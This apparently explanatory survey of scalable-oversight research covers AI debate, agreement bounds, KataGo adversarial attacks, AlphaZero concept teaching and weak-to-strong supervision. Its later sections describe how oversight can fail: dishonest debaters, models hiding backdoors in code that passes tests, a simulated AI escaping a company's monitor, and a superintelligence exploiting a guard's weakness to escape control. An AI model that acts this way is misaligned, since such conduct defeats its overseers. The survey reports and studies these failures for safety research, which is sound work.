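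Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing they require, to work out which problems this method could settle. With one adviser, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computing can settle problems in the class NP, where a yes answer comes with a short proof, as Cole's did. With two perfect debaters arguing in front of her, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. For example, she might want to know whether the first player can force a win within 20 moves in a board game with 30 legal moves in every position. There are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible sequences of moves, but the debaters play only one game, perfectly, and she checks who won.

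The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge gets the last small question right. Perfect play could take an enormous amount of computing, and developers would need experiments to find out whether training produces it. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, points out that debate relies critically on "a correct and unbiased human judge".

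Beth Barnes and Christiano described a more awkward problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can give a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose it claims that Lucas's number is prime because nothing in the first million whole numbers (apart from 1) divides it, nothing in the second million does, and so on up to the number's square root, which is about 12 billion. Exactly one of these roughly 12,000 statements is false. An honest opponent who knew only what Lucas knew would be sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say where. If it guessed, the judge would almost certainly check a true statement and side with the liar. In this case it could present Lucas's proof instead, but for many questions it would have no such proof. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because a sound one would look the same to her.

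Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras reduced the computing an honest debater needs in *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (2023). They assume that people could in principle answer the question by following a fixed procedure made up of small human judgements. A million one-minute judgements would take one person nearly two years without sleep. In their protocols, the judge makes only a few of the judgements, and the honest debater does only somewhat more work than the procedure requires, even if its opponent can do exponentially more. People may be inconsistent, saying yes to the same question 70% of the time, but the final answer must not be too sensitive to such percentages. This would suit a huge literature review, which people know how to divide into steps. It wouldn't help with answers that a superintelligence reached in a way nobody could turn into a procedure,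 which might include some of its most valuable ones.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses hidden flaws. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, so it doesn't have to know which ones are false. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one a person can judge. With Lucas's number, the estimator could give each range of a million numbers a 1 in 12,000 chance of containing a divisor. A prover that didn't know where the divisor was couldn't show that any particular estimate was wrong, so it would gain nothing by hiding the flaw.

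Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that slightly changing the probabilities of its parts makes little difference to the conclusion. The argument about Lucas's number is very unstable. If 12,000 independent steps each have a 1 in 12,000 chance of being false, the chance that they are all true is only about 37%. An average of 12,000 measurements is stable, because a tiny error in each measurement causes only a tiny error in the average. So the theorem doesn't help an honest debater whose claim depends on a long series of steps that must all be true. Many mathematical proofs have this form, but Lean can check those.

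### What it would cost to agree

With Lean or a debate, the person doesn't have to learn everything the system knows. Nayebi asks how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to reach agreement. The model has *M* objectives and *N* agents, some of them human. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1, and *D* is the number of states that could matter to it. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages about the score they expect. They agree when their expectations are within ε of one another with probability at least 1 − δ. Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational and honest and, in the basic version, have unlimited computing power. If even these agents need a lot of communication to agree, real people and machines should need at least as much.

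Nayebi proves that agreement is always possible and takes, up to constants, at most *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For two agents and one objective, this is about *D* + 1/(ε²δ²). If ε and δ are both 0.1 and the objective depends on forty yes-or-no facts, *D* is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, and the second term is 10,000. Ignoring the constants, two agents who exchanged one message a second would need about 35,000 years. If they shared a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differed only because they had seen different evidence, they would need about 1/(δε²) messages, however large *D* is, according to an earlier version of the paper (Nayebi 2025). In this example, that is 1,000 messages, which would take less than 17 minutes.

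The longer time is an upper bound, so a better method might be much faster. Nayebi also proves a lower bound: for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method needs at least about *MN*² log(1/ε) bits. For two agents, one objective and ε = 0.1, that is about 13 bits. Ten agents with a thousand objectives would need about 330,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, which is less than a photograph on a phone. Nayebi's conclusion that nobody could encode "all human values" therefore depends on the number of values being enormous, as it would be if every state of the world had a separate objective.

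*D* appears in a lower bound only if Nayebi restricts the method. Under these restrictions, the agents must first build a common prior in a particular way, and each message bit can shift the relative likelihood of two states only by a limited factor. The agents then have to exchange about *MN*²(*D*ν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart their starting beliefs are. With ν = 0.01 and *D* = 2⁴⁰, two agents with one objective would need to exchange about 5.5 gigabytes. Two computers could do that in minutes, but no person could read that much.

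Agents with limited computing power have a worse problem because they must learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. Some differences are so rare that the agents might need about *e*ᴰ samples to find them. Even if *D* were only 40, that would take over 7,000 years at a million samples a second. Nayebi concludes that "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space. This is a good reason to expect gaps in any test, but the gaps won't necessarily be where a failure would be catastrophic.

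Nayebi therefore recommends having few objectives, looking for structure that makes *D* smaller, and concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety. If only ten of the forty facts mattered, *D* would fall to 1,024 and the two agents would need about three hours. Nayebi's plain-language summary, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, gives the example of a coding agent, which has to write working, well-documented programs but doesn't have to resolve moral philosophy. In the comments, a reader suggests that a model could learn most human values from its training text, so developers would only have to send a short message. Nayebi replies that someone still has to supply all the bits at some stage, and the reader answers that the bits in training text are very easy to get. Both points are right, and together they mean that a large bound in bits doesn't necessarily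 mean a lot of work for people.

A checker also does not need to agree with the system. A person using Freivalds' test could disagree with the machine about a trillion states of the world and still establish that its matrix product was correct. But agreement would not be enough for safety if the system were dishonest, because it could send whatever messages made people think it agreed.

### Whether the target is too small to hit

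Yao (2025) goes much further than Nayebi, arguing in *The Alignment Trap* that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Developers use machine learning because nobody can list every rule for behaving well. Yao argues that teaching a system those rules would require comprehensive examples, which only someone who already knew the rules completely could provide. But people often label examples correctly without being able to state the rule. A teacher can recognise bullying in the playground without a definition that covers every case. A system trained on her examples might still generalise badly, but researchers would have to study the system to find out.

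Yao supports this argument with five claimed theorems. One is that perfectly safe systems take up no volume in the space of all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. The number 0.5 likewise takes up no length on the line from 0 to 1, so a random pick would never land exactly on it, but anyone can write it down. Training doesn't pick weights at random, so the size of the target is poor evidence about whether developers can hit it. Yao also claims that safety rules contain too much incompressible information for any feasible network to store, but elsewhere in the paper calls safety "a highly compressible concept".

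Another of the theorems states that checking whether a system is safe is "coNP-complete". In problems of this kind, a single bad input is enough to prove a system unsafe, but no known method can prove every safe system safe in a reasonable time. Großmann, who cites this theorem to support his own argument, accepts that such results describe the worst case and that a restricted system might still be easy to verify. In 2017, for example, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is as hard as any problem in NP, but in the same paper they verified such properties for real networks designed to stop drones from colliding. Each of those networks had only 300 hidden units, so this doesn't show that anyone could do the same for a model with billions of weights.

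Worst cases matter more when someone might create one on purpose. Großmann reports a proof by Ball and colleagues (2026) that someone could build language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Much of Yao's conclusion comes from the paper's assumptions. One is that a system can fit any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs. This is realistic for large networks, but it describes everything a network could do with some choice of weights, while developers only have to check the weights they have. Another is that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that it will not cause a catastrophe on any input. Many people who want AI to be safe would accept a weaker standard than proof.

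Yao also assumes that people will tolerate less risk as systems become more powerful, until the acceptable error approaches zero. Yao models this on a curve from risk analysis, in which the acceptable frequency of an accident falls as the number of deaths rises. Suppose people accept a one in a thousand chance each year of an accident that kills ten, and proportionally less for bigger accidents. For one that kills eight billion people, they would accept a chance of about one in 800 billion a year. That is above zero, but no amount of testing could establish that a system's risk is so low. Yao says that the theorems also cover small errors above zero, but they would still be worst-case results. The assumption is a good reason to want proofs about very powerful systems, but it gives little reason to think that nobody could provide them.

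### Which properties people can write down

Proofs are useful only for properties that someone can state. Some properties that matter for safety are easy to state. For example, a payment program must never send more than £500 without a manager's approval, and a program must never write to another program's memory. But a precise statement can be long. The specification for the operating-system core seL4 ran to nearly 5,000 lines, more than half the length of the program itself, so it could easily have contained mistakes.

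Sometimes people can precisely state only part of what they want. A company might require that a system never send customer records to an outside address, and an engineer could check every message for customer records. The system might still leak them by slightly varying when it sends innocent messages. It could also obey the £500 rule and still talk the manager into approving a fraud.

Some answers need no formal statement because people can try them out. If an AI designs a battery, engineers can build one and measure how long it lasts without knowing the chemistry behind it. This works when the trial is safe and the result comes quickly. But a drug might cause harm only after thirty years, and a government can't try out a treaty several times to see how often it leads to war.

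Nobody knows how to define manipulation precisely enough for a program like Lean to check for it. A judge in a debate wouldn't need a definition, because she could read a letter and decide whether it was manipulative. But the debate theorems assume that she judges the last small question correctly, and a system good at manipulation might be able to influence her judgement.

In *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, Nayebi tries to avoid the vaguest values by giving a system five aims in strict order: defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible changes, and only then do its task. When a reader asked where the list forbade killing everyone, Nayebi replied that the fourth aim covers it. Some of this is easy to make precise. For example, an engineer can require a machine to stop within a second of someone pressing a button, and then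 test whether it does. Nayebi's mathematical model also rules out true but misleading statements that would make people less able to use the switch. To check a real system for those, however, someone would have to decide which of its true statements were misleading.

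## Chess and Go programs that already exceed their makers

Anyone who knows the rules of a board game can easily tell who won, but understanding how they won can be much harder. The best chess and Go programs play moves that even world champions can't always explain. Researchers have studied these programs more closely than any other systems whose choices experts can't fully follow.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

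*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its ultimate goals. A person who could predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions. Likewise, anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

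This is right about a person working unaided. *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes the same argument but says that programmers lose the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". If a chess program makes no random choices, someone can predict its moves by running a second copy on the same position. In principle she could do the copy's work by hand, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a minute she would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of it.

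The proof also concerns predicting every decision, not most of them. If a player loses her queen and can safely take the other queen in return, a beginner can predict that she will. Yampolskiy accepts that people can make such predictions, writing that unpredictability "does not imply that better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible". He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied grids of cells that change according to simple rules and found they could predict the large-scale pattern without working out what each cell would do.

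He nevertheless concludes, as he does in his work on control, that completely safe AI is impossible. The proof doesn't establish this, because unpredictable behaviour can stay within limits. A chess program may surprise its programmers, but if they have connected it only to a screen that displays its chosen move, it can only pick a legal move.

People can also be unsure what a system will do next but nearly certain of the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it and told him that no one could write such a story.

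Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you could write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, could then choose its moves at random according to your probabilities. You would have the same expectations about either program's next move, but you should expect to do much better against RandomBlue. When Deep Blue plays a move you thought very unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You know that Deep Blue picks moves because they lead to winning, and you can't express that as probabilities for single moves.

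Elo ratings can be used to predict how a chess player will score against an opponent, without any knowledge of the moves. A player's rating goes up after good results and down after bad ones. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, her expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The expected score is 0.5 with equal ratings, 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, with a lead of 400 points, and 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, with a lead of 800.

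The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the strongest programs are rated above 3600 on computer rating lists. If the two scales matched, Carlsen at his best could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games. They don't match exactly, because the programs earn their ratings by playing one another. A small rating lead makes the result much less certain. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, the score the rating formula predicts for a lead of only about 60 rating points.

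All this depends on knowing what the system is trying to achieve. If a grandmaster is trying to lose to her six-year-old nephew, the formula will still predict that she wins nearly every game, and it will be wrong nearly every time, because she can also use her skill to lose. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had written it to search for winning positions, but nobody writes a general AI system's aims into its weights this way.

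Arbital suggests inferring a system's goal from what its actions have led to. This works for a chess program, but could fail for a system that was waiting to act on its goal. Arbital also points out that people may be surer of a system's methods than of its goals. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electricity without knowing what the machine was for. The same reasoning suggests that an AI with almost any ambitious goal would find energy and money useful.

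Yampolskiy quotes two writers who are more optimistic about prediction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that people could predict the broad shape of a world run by superintelligence from its creators' likely values. But this works only if the creators succeed in giving the system those values, which is the alignment problem. Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. That would rule out faster-than-light signals, but not the many disasters that are physically possible.

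A predictable result is reassuring only if people want it. An amateur can be almost certain that a modern chess program will beat him, but knowing this doesn't help him avoid losing.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

The Elo formula treats skill as a single number, so a player who beats a champion should easily beat amateurs. Experiments with the Go program KataGo show that this prediction can be badly wrong.

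In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses the network to search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

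Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents, called adversaries, to beat KataGo. Each adversary started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side of the games. It couldn't read KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies. The researchers trained it first against an early, weaker version of KataGo, then against stronger versions with more search as it began to win.

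Their first adversary used 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It relied on a technicality in the rules KataGo was using, under which an area doesn't count as a player's territory if it still contains enemy stones, even doomed ones. The adversary scattered stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them, which let the game end because a game of Go ends when both players pass. When the researchers added a rule to stop KataGo passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

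The researchers then trained a second adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting that makes it much stronger than the best humans.

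The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs can beat the adversary, and professionals would do so easily. The Elo formula doesn't apply to a cycle like this. If it did, the adversary's results against KataGo would rate it about 620 points higher. KataGo's rating reflects how well it plays against the kinds of opponents it has faced, and none of them played like the adversary.

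More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With so few games, the second figure could easily be off by 12 points or more. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, without any training against it, although a player that loses to amateurs would be expected to win none.

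People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat almost anyone.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with the ring attack under way. The old adversary almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

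*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more such positions, and also tested two other defences. In one, KataGo went through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and KataGo learned to beat that adversary. By the end, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against.

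The other defence tested an explanation of the weakness. KataGo's type of network builds up its view of the board from small patches. KataGo's developer suspected that the program had learned to judge whether a group was safe by a method that worked on small groups but failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players.

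They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (version of December 2023) | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (version of December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (version of May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
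| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences stopped every new attack, and several attacks used less than a tenth of the computing used to train the program they beat. To a human, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend against. The result for the transformer suggests that KataGo's type of network is not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never face a strategy that those copies would not try.

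The defences did help, though. The separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions. Learning to resist known attacks also took relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if researchers could produce many more attacks with little computing, train it against a variety of opponents, or let it keep learning while under attack.

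Researchers expect robustness to be harder to achieve outside games, since Go gives an attacker few options and the Go program KataGo is far better at it than people are. That seems likely, but designers outside games also have more ways to limit mistakes. For example, KataGo has to choose a move on every turn, whereas a system that approves loans can pass an unusual application to a human. This works only if the system detects that the application is unusual, and KataGo estimated a high chance of winning in the positions where it was about to lose.

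These experiments matter most for plans to have one powerful AI guard another. A guard that outperforms humans on ordinary cases could still have a weakness that the guarded system finds, especially if that system can practise against a copy of the guard. People might also find weaknesses in a superintelligence and use them to control it. But the researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked, and it didn't change between games. A superintelligence trying to escape human control might not allow that, and could correct a weakness after someone used it once.

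### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts encoded in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

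When AlphaZero analyses a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers assumed they could represent a concept as a list of weights, *v*, of the same length. Multiplying each number in *z* by the matching weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They looked for a *v* that scored a line of play AlphaZero preferred at least as high, at every step, as lines it had considered but rated lower. They also kept the total size of the weights as small as possible so that most would be zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the comparison.

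Fewer than 18 in every 1,000 concepts survived both stages of filtering. The researchers first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions where the concept applied, and this stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for them better than human games did.

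Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved a set of puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, 4 to 7 out of 12, 3 to 5 out of 12, and 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

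In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves it further forward, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then brings it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference is that Black's pawn is now one square further forward. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade. Here White is better after the trade because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, but White would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

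The experiment is only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. It tested just four grandmasters, and the later puzzles may have been easier for some of them. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may also have encouraged them to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to test this. The researchers did make such a comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions. The scores measure how often the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero, because its answer was counted as the correct one.

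Still, the experiment is evidence that people can learn from a system that plays better than they do, even when nobody can fully explain the lesson. The researchers described the concept behind the bishop puzzle but said their explanation might not capture all of it. The grandmasters still missed more than half of the later puzzles, and the selection favoured concepts that were easy to teach, so the result gives little idea of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

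Professional Go players have been learning from programs for years without this kind of help. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026, using KataGo to measure how much the fate of each part of the board depended on the others. Professional games became more interconnected and closer to those of the programs, especially in the years after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. This fits the idea that players were learning from AI, but the rise began after 2008, well before AlphaGo, and the study can't rule out other causes. Human players still make more mistakes as a complicated game goes on.

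Studying a program's good moves doesn't necessarily reveal its faults. Players had used KataGo as a practice partner and analyst since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before they trained a program to look for weaknesses.

### What is different outside a game

The rules of chess and Go don't change, so developers can let a program practise on millions of games like the ones it will later play. They can also list every legal move in a given position. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, and none of them can hurt anyone. A general system that writes software or sends messages has far more options than anyone could check in advance.

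The rules also define winning, so AlphaZero's training could reward the real goal. Developers of general systems usually have to reward a stand-in for what they want. Greater skill would then make people more confident that the system would succeed at something, but not that it would do what its developers wanted.

AlphaZero has no aims outside the game, so the grandmasters had no reason to suspect that its moves were meant to mislead them. A general system with aims of its own might teach people only what served those aims. Schut and colleagues extracted the concepts from AlphaZero's internals instead of asking it for an explanation, which might make this kind of deception harder. But they applied the method only to a chess program, and language models deal with far more than one game.

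## Experiments in which weaker supervisors train and judge stronger models

Training on people's judgements works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a superintelligence wrote a million lines of difficult code, its overseers might approve something dangerous, and training would then reinforce it. No superintelligence exists to study, so researchers set up a similar gap in ability, for example by having a small model supervise a larger one or asking a person to judge an argument about an article she hasn't read. The researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how often the weaker party goes wrong and which methods help.

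### A small model as the teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used small language models to stand in for people and larger ones to stand in for superintelligence. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took roughly ten million times as much computing to pre-train as the smallest. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and then trained a large model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained the large model on correct answers to measure how well it could do with error-free supervision.

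Their measure of success is the "performance gap recovered". If the teacher's accuracy is *W*, the student's is *S*, and the large model's accuracy after training on correct answers is *C*, the share recovered is (*S* − *W*)/(*C* − *W*). Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. A score of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means that it did as well as the large model trained on correct answers.

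A large student model may outperform its teacher even though training rewards it for copying the teacher's labels. The student has already learned a great deal in pre-training, so the labels may only need to show it which task to do. Similarly, a translator who gets a badly spelled note from her boss can work out which letter he wants translated without copying his spelling.

Students did almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

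| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About 25% with the smallest teacher and largest student; often above 50% with better teachers | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers; sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
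| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preferences, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The weak result on preferences matters most for alignment because developers use reward models, which predict people's preferences, to score other models during reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models. They left for future work the effects of training another model to score highly with such a reward model, which could make the reward model's errors more serious.

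The confidence reward helps when the student is right and the teacher is wrong, as often happens with factual questions. But if a student had a mistaken idea of what people want, the same reward could make it keep that idea despite their corrections.

Burns and colleagues describe two ways their experiments may be too easy. One is that a superhuman model would probably be very good at predicting what people say. Suppose engineers label bridge designs as safe or unsafe and sometimes overlook a flaw. A model could learn to recognise safe bridges or to predict what an engineer would say. These give different answers only where the engineers are wrong, and in those cases predicting the engineer matches the labels. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but nobody had pre-trained them to imitate small models.

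The student models had also probably been trained on human discussions of similar questions, so the right answers were already familiar. A superintelligence might know things that no person has written down, and that knowledge could be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues tested a small version of this problem with images. They took a student that had learned from unlabeled images and trained it on labels from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The student still became considerably more accurate than AlexNet.

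A student can also pick up its teacher's mistakes if training goes on too long. On the preference task, students much larger than their teachers often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. The researchers could see when to stop because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a superintelligence would not have. A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), likewise attributes the method's main limits to the weak teacher's quality and to overtraining on its labels.

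### Judges who know less than the debaters

Overseers can ask a stronger model to argue its case instead of training it on their own answers. In "consultancy", one model argues for an answer while a weaker judge questions it. The theory of debate assumes that the judge gets the last small question right, so researchers have tested how well fallible judges do, often comparing debate with consultancy.

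In the early experiments, the debaters had typically read an article that the judge could not see. Michael et al. (2023) used human debaters, while Khan et al. (2024) and Kenton et al. (2024) used language models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises their finding that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opposing debater has a reason to point that evidence out.

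Newer experiments have more mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expert knowledge to assess. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A gain that large would be unlikely if debate made no difference (p = 0.028), but the judges were still wrong about 42% of the time. On related topics, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which is no evidence of a real effect (p = 1.0). Judges who were highly confident after a debate were right more often, which could help overseers decide when to look further.

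When weaker AI models were the judges, debate sometimes helped significantly, but in most settings it brought no comparable gain, and it sometimes made the judges less accurate. This is a problem for using debate on a large scale, because people could judge only a tiny fraction of what a widely used system produces.

Some judges may do better if the advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models tried to settle their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. This is encouraging because people overseeing a superintelligence would be weak judges. However, the result comes from only one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation is riskier than debate if the advisers are dishonest, since they could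 agree on something false.

A judge's verdicts can also serve as training labels, like the labels from Burns and colleagues' small models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the labels a weak judge gives after a debate with those it gives after a consultancy or after reading only the answer, and finds that debate works better.

### Four games between a guard and an escape artist

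Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. In their experiments, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini", usually a more capable model, in one of four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find the player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which is right.
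- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program that still passes its normal tests, and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates and decides after five rounds whether the AI got out.

Each model got one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A general lead of 400 points means that voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. They then used lines fitted to the ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of that size, even with the best number of intermediate overseers:

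| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher estimated success rate than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, a Guard who acted at random would almost never win, so a 10% success rate reflects some skill. The estimated rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger, except in Debate, where the rate levels off at about 50%.

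The direction of the fitted lines may be more useful than the percentages. On the main set of debate questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at persuading a judge as debaters. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors. Stronger attackers were better at writing working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to spot. Developers could look for forms of oversight that, like Debate, get easier as the overseer improves.

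These experiments were simple games between models that researchers had told to misbehave. In Wargames, the model narrating the stories put the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, in 12% of them, so the results may partly reflect how that one model tells stories. The 9.4% figure is not an estimate of the chance of containing a real superintelligence. The experiments do show that oversight can fail most of the time when the supervisor is much weaker than the model it oversees, even in games designed to study oversight.

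### Aligning only the next generation

Researchers hope to keep the gap in capability between supervisor and system small by aligning systems in stages. People would align a system slightly more capable than the ones they already trust, then have it help them align the next, and so on. By the time they had to align a superintelligence, they would have help from a system nearly as capable.

Burns and colleagues' chess experiment is a small test of this idea. Labels passed through models of intermediate size gave better results than labels passed straight from the smallest model to the largest. But the method helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on preferences. Engels and colleagues calculated that extra steps help when overseers have the advantage over equally capable opponents. If the opponents have the advantage, a single step appears best, because each extra step is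 another chance to fail.

Every handover in the chain has to succeed. If there are ten and each succeeds with probability 0.99, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If each succeeds with probability 0.95, it is about 0.60. Nobody could establish a success rate of 0.99 from the record of handovers alone, since by the 3/*n* rule that would take about 300 handovers without a failure.

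Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the handovers are independent, which they wouldn't be if they relied on the same methods and assumptions. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and nothing else can go wrong, the chance that they all succeed is 95% rather than 60%.

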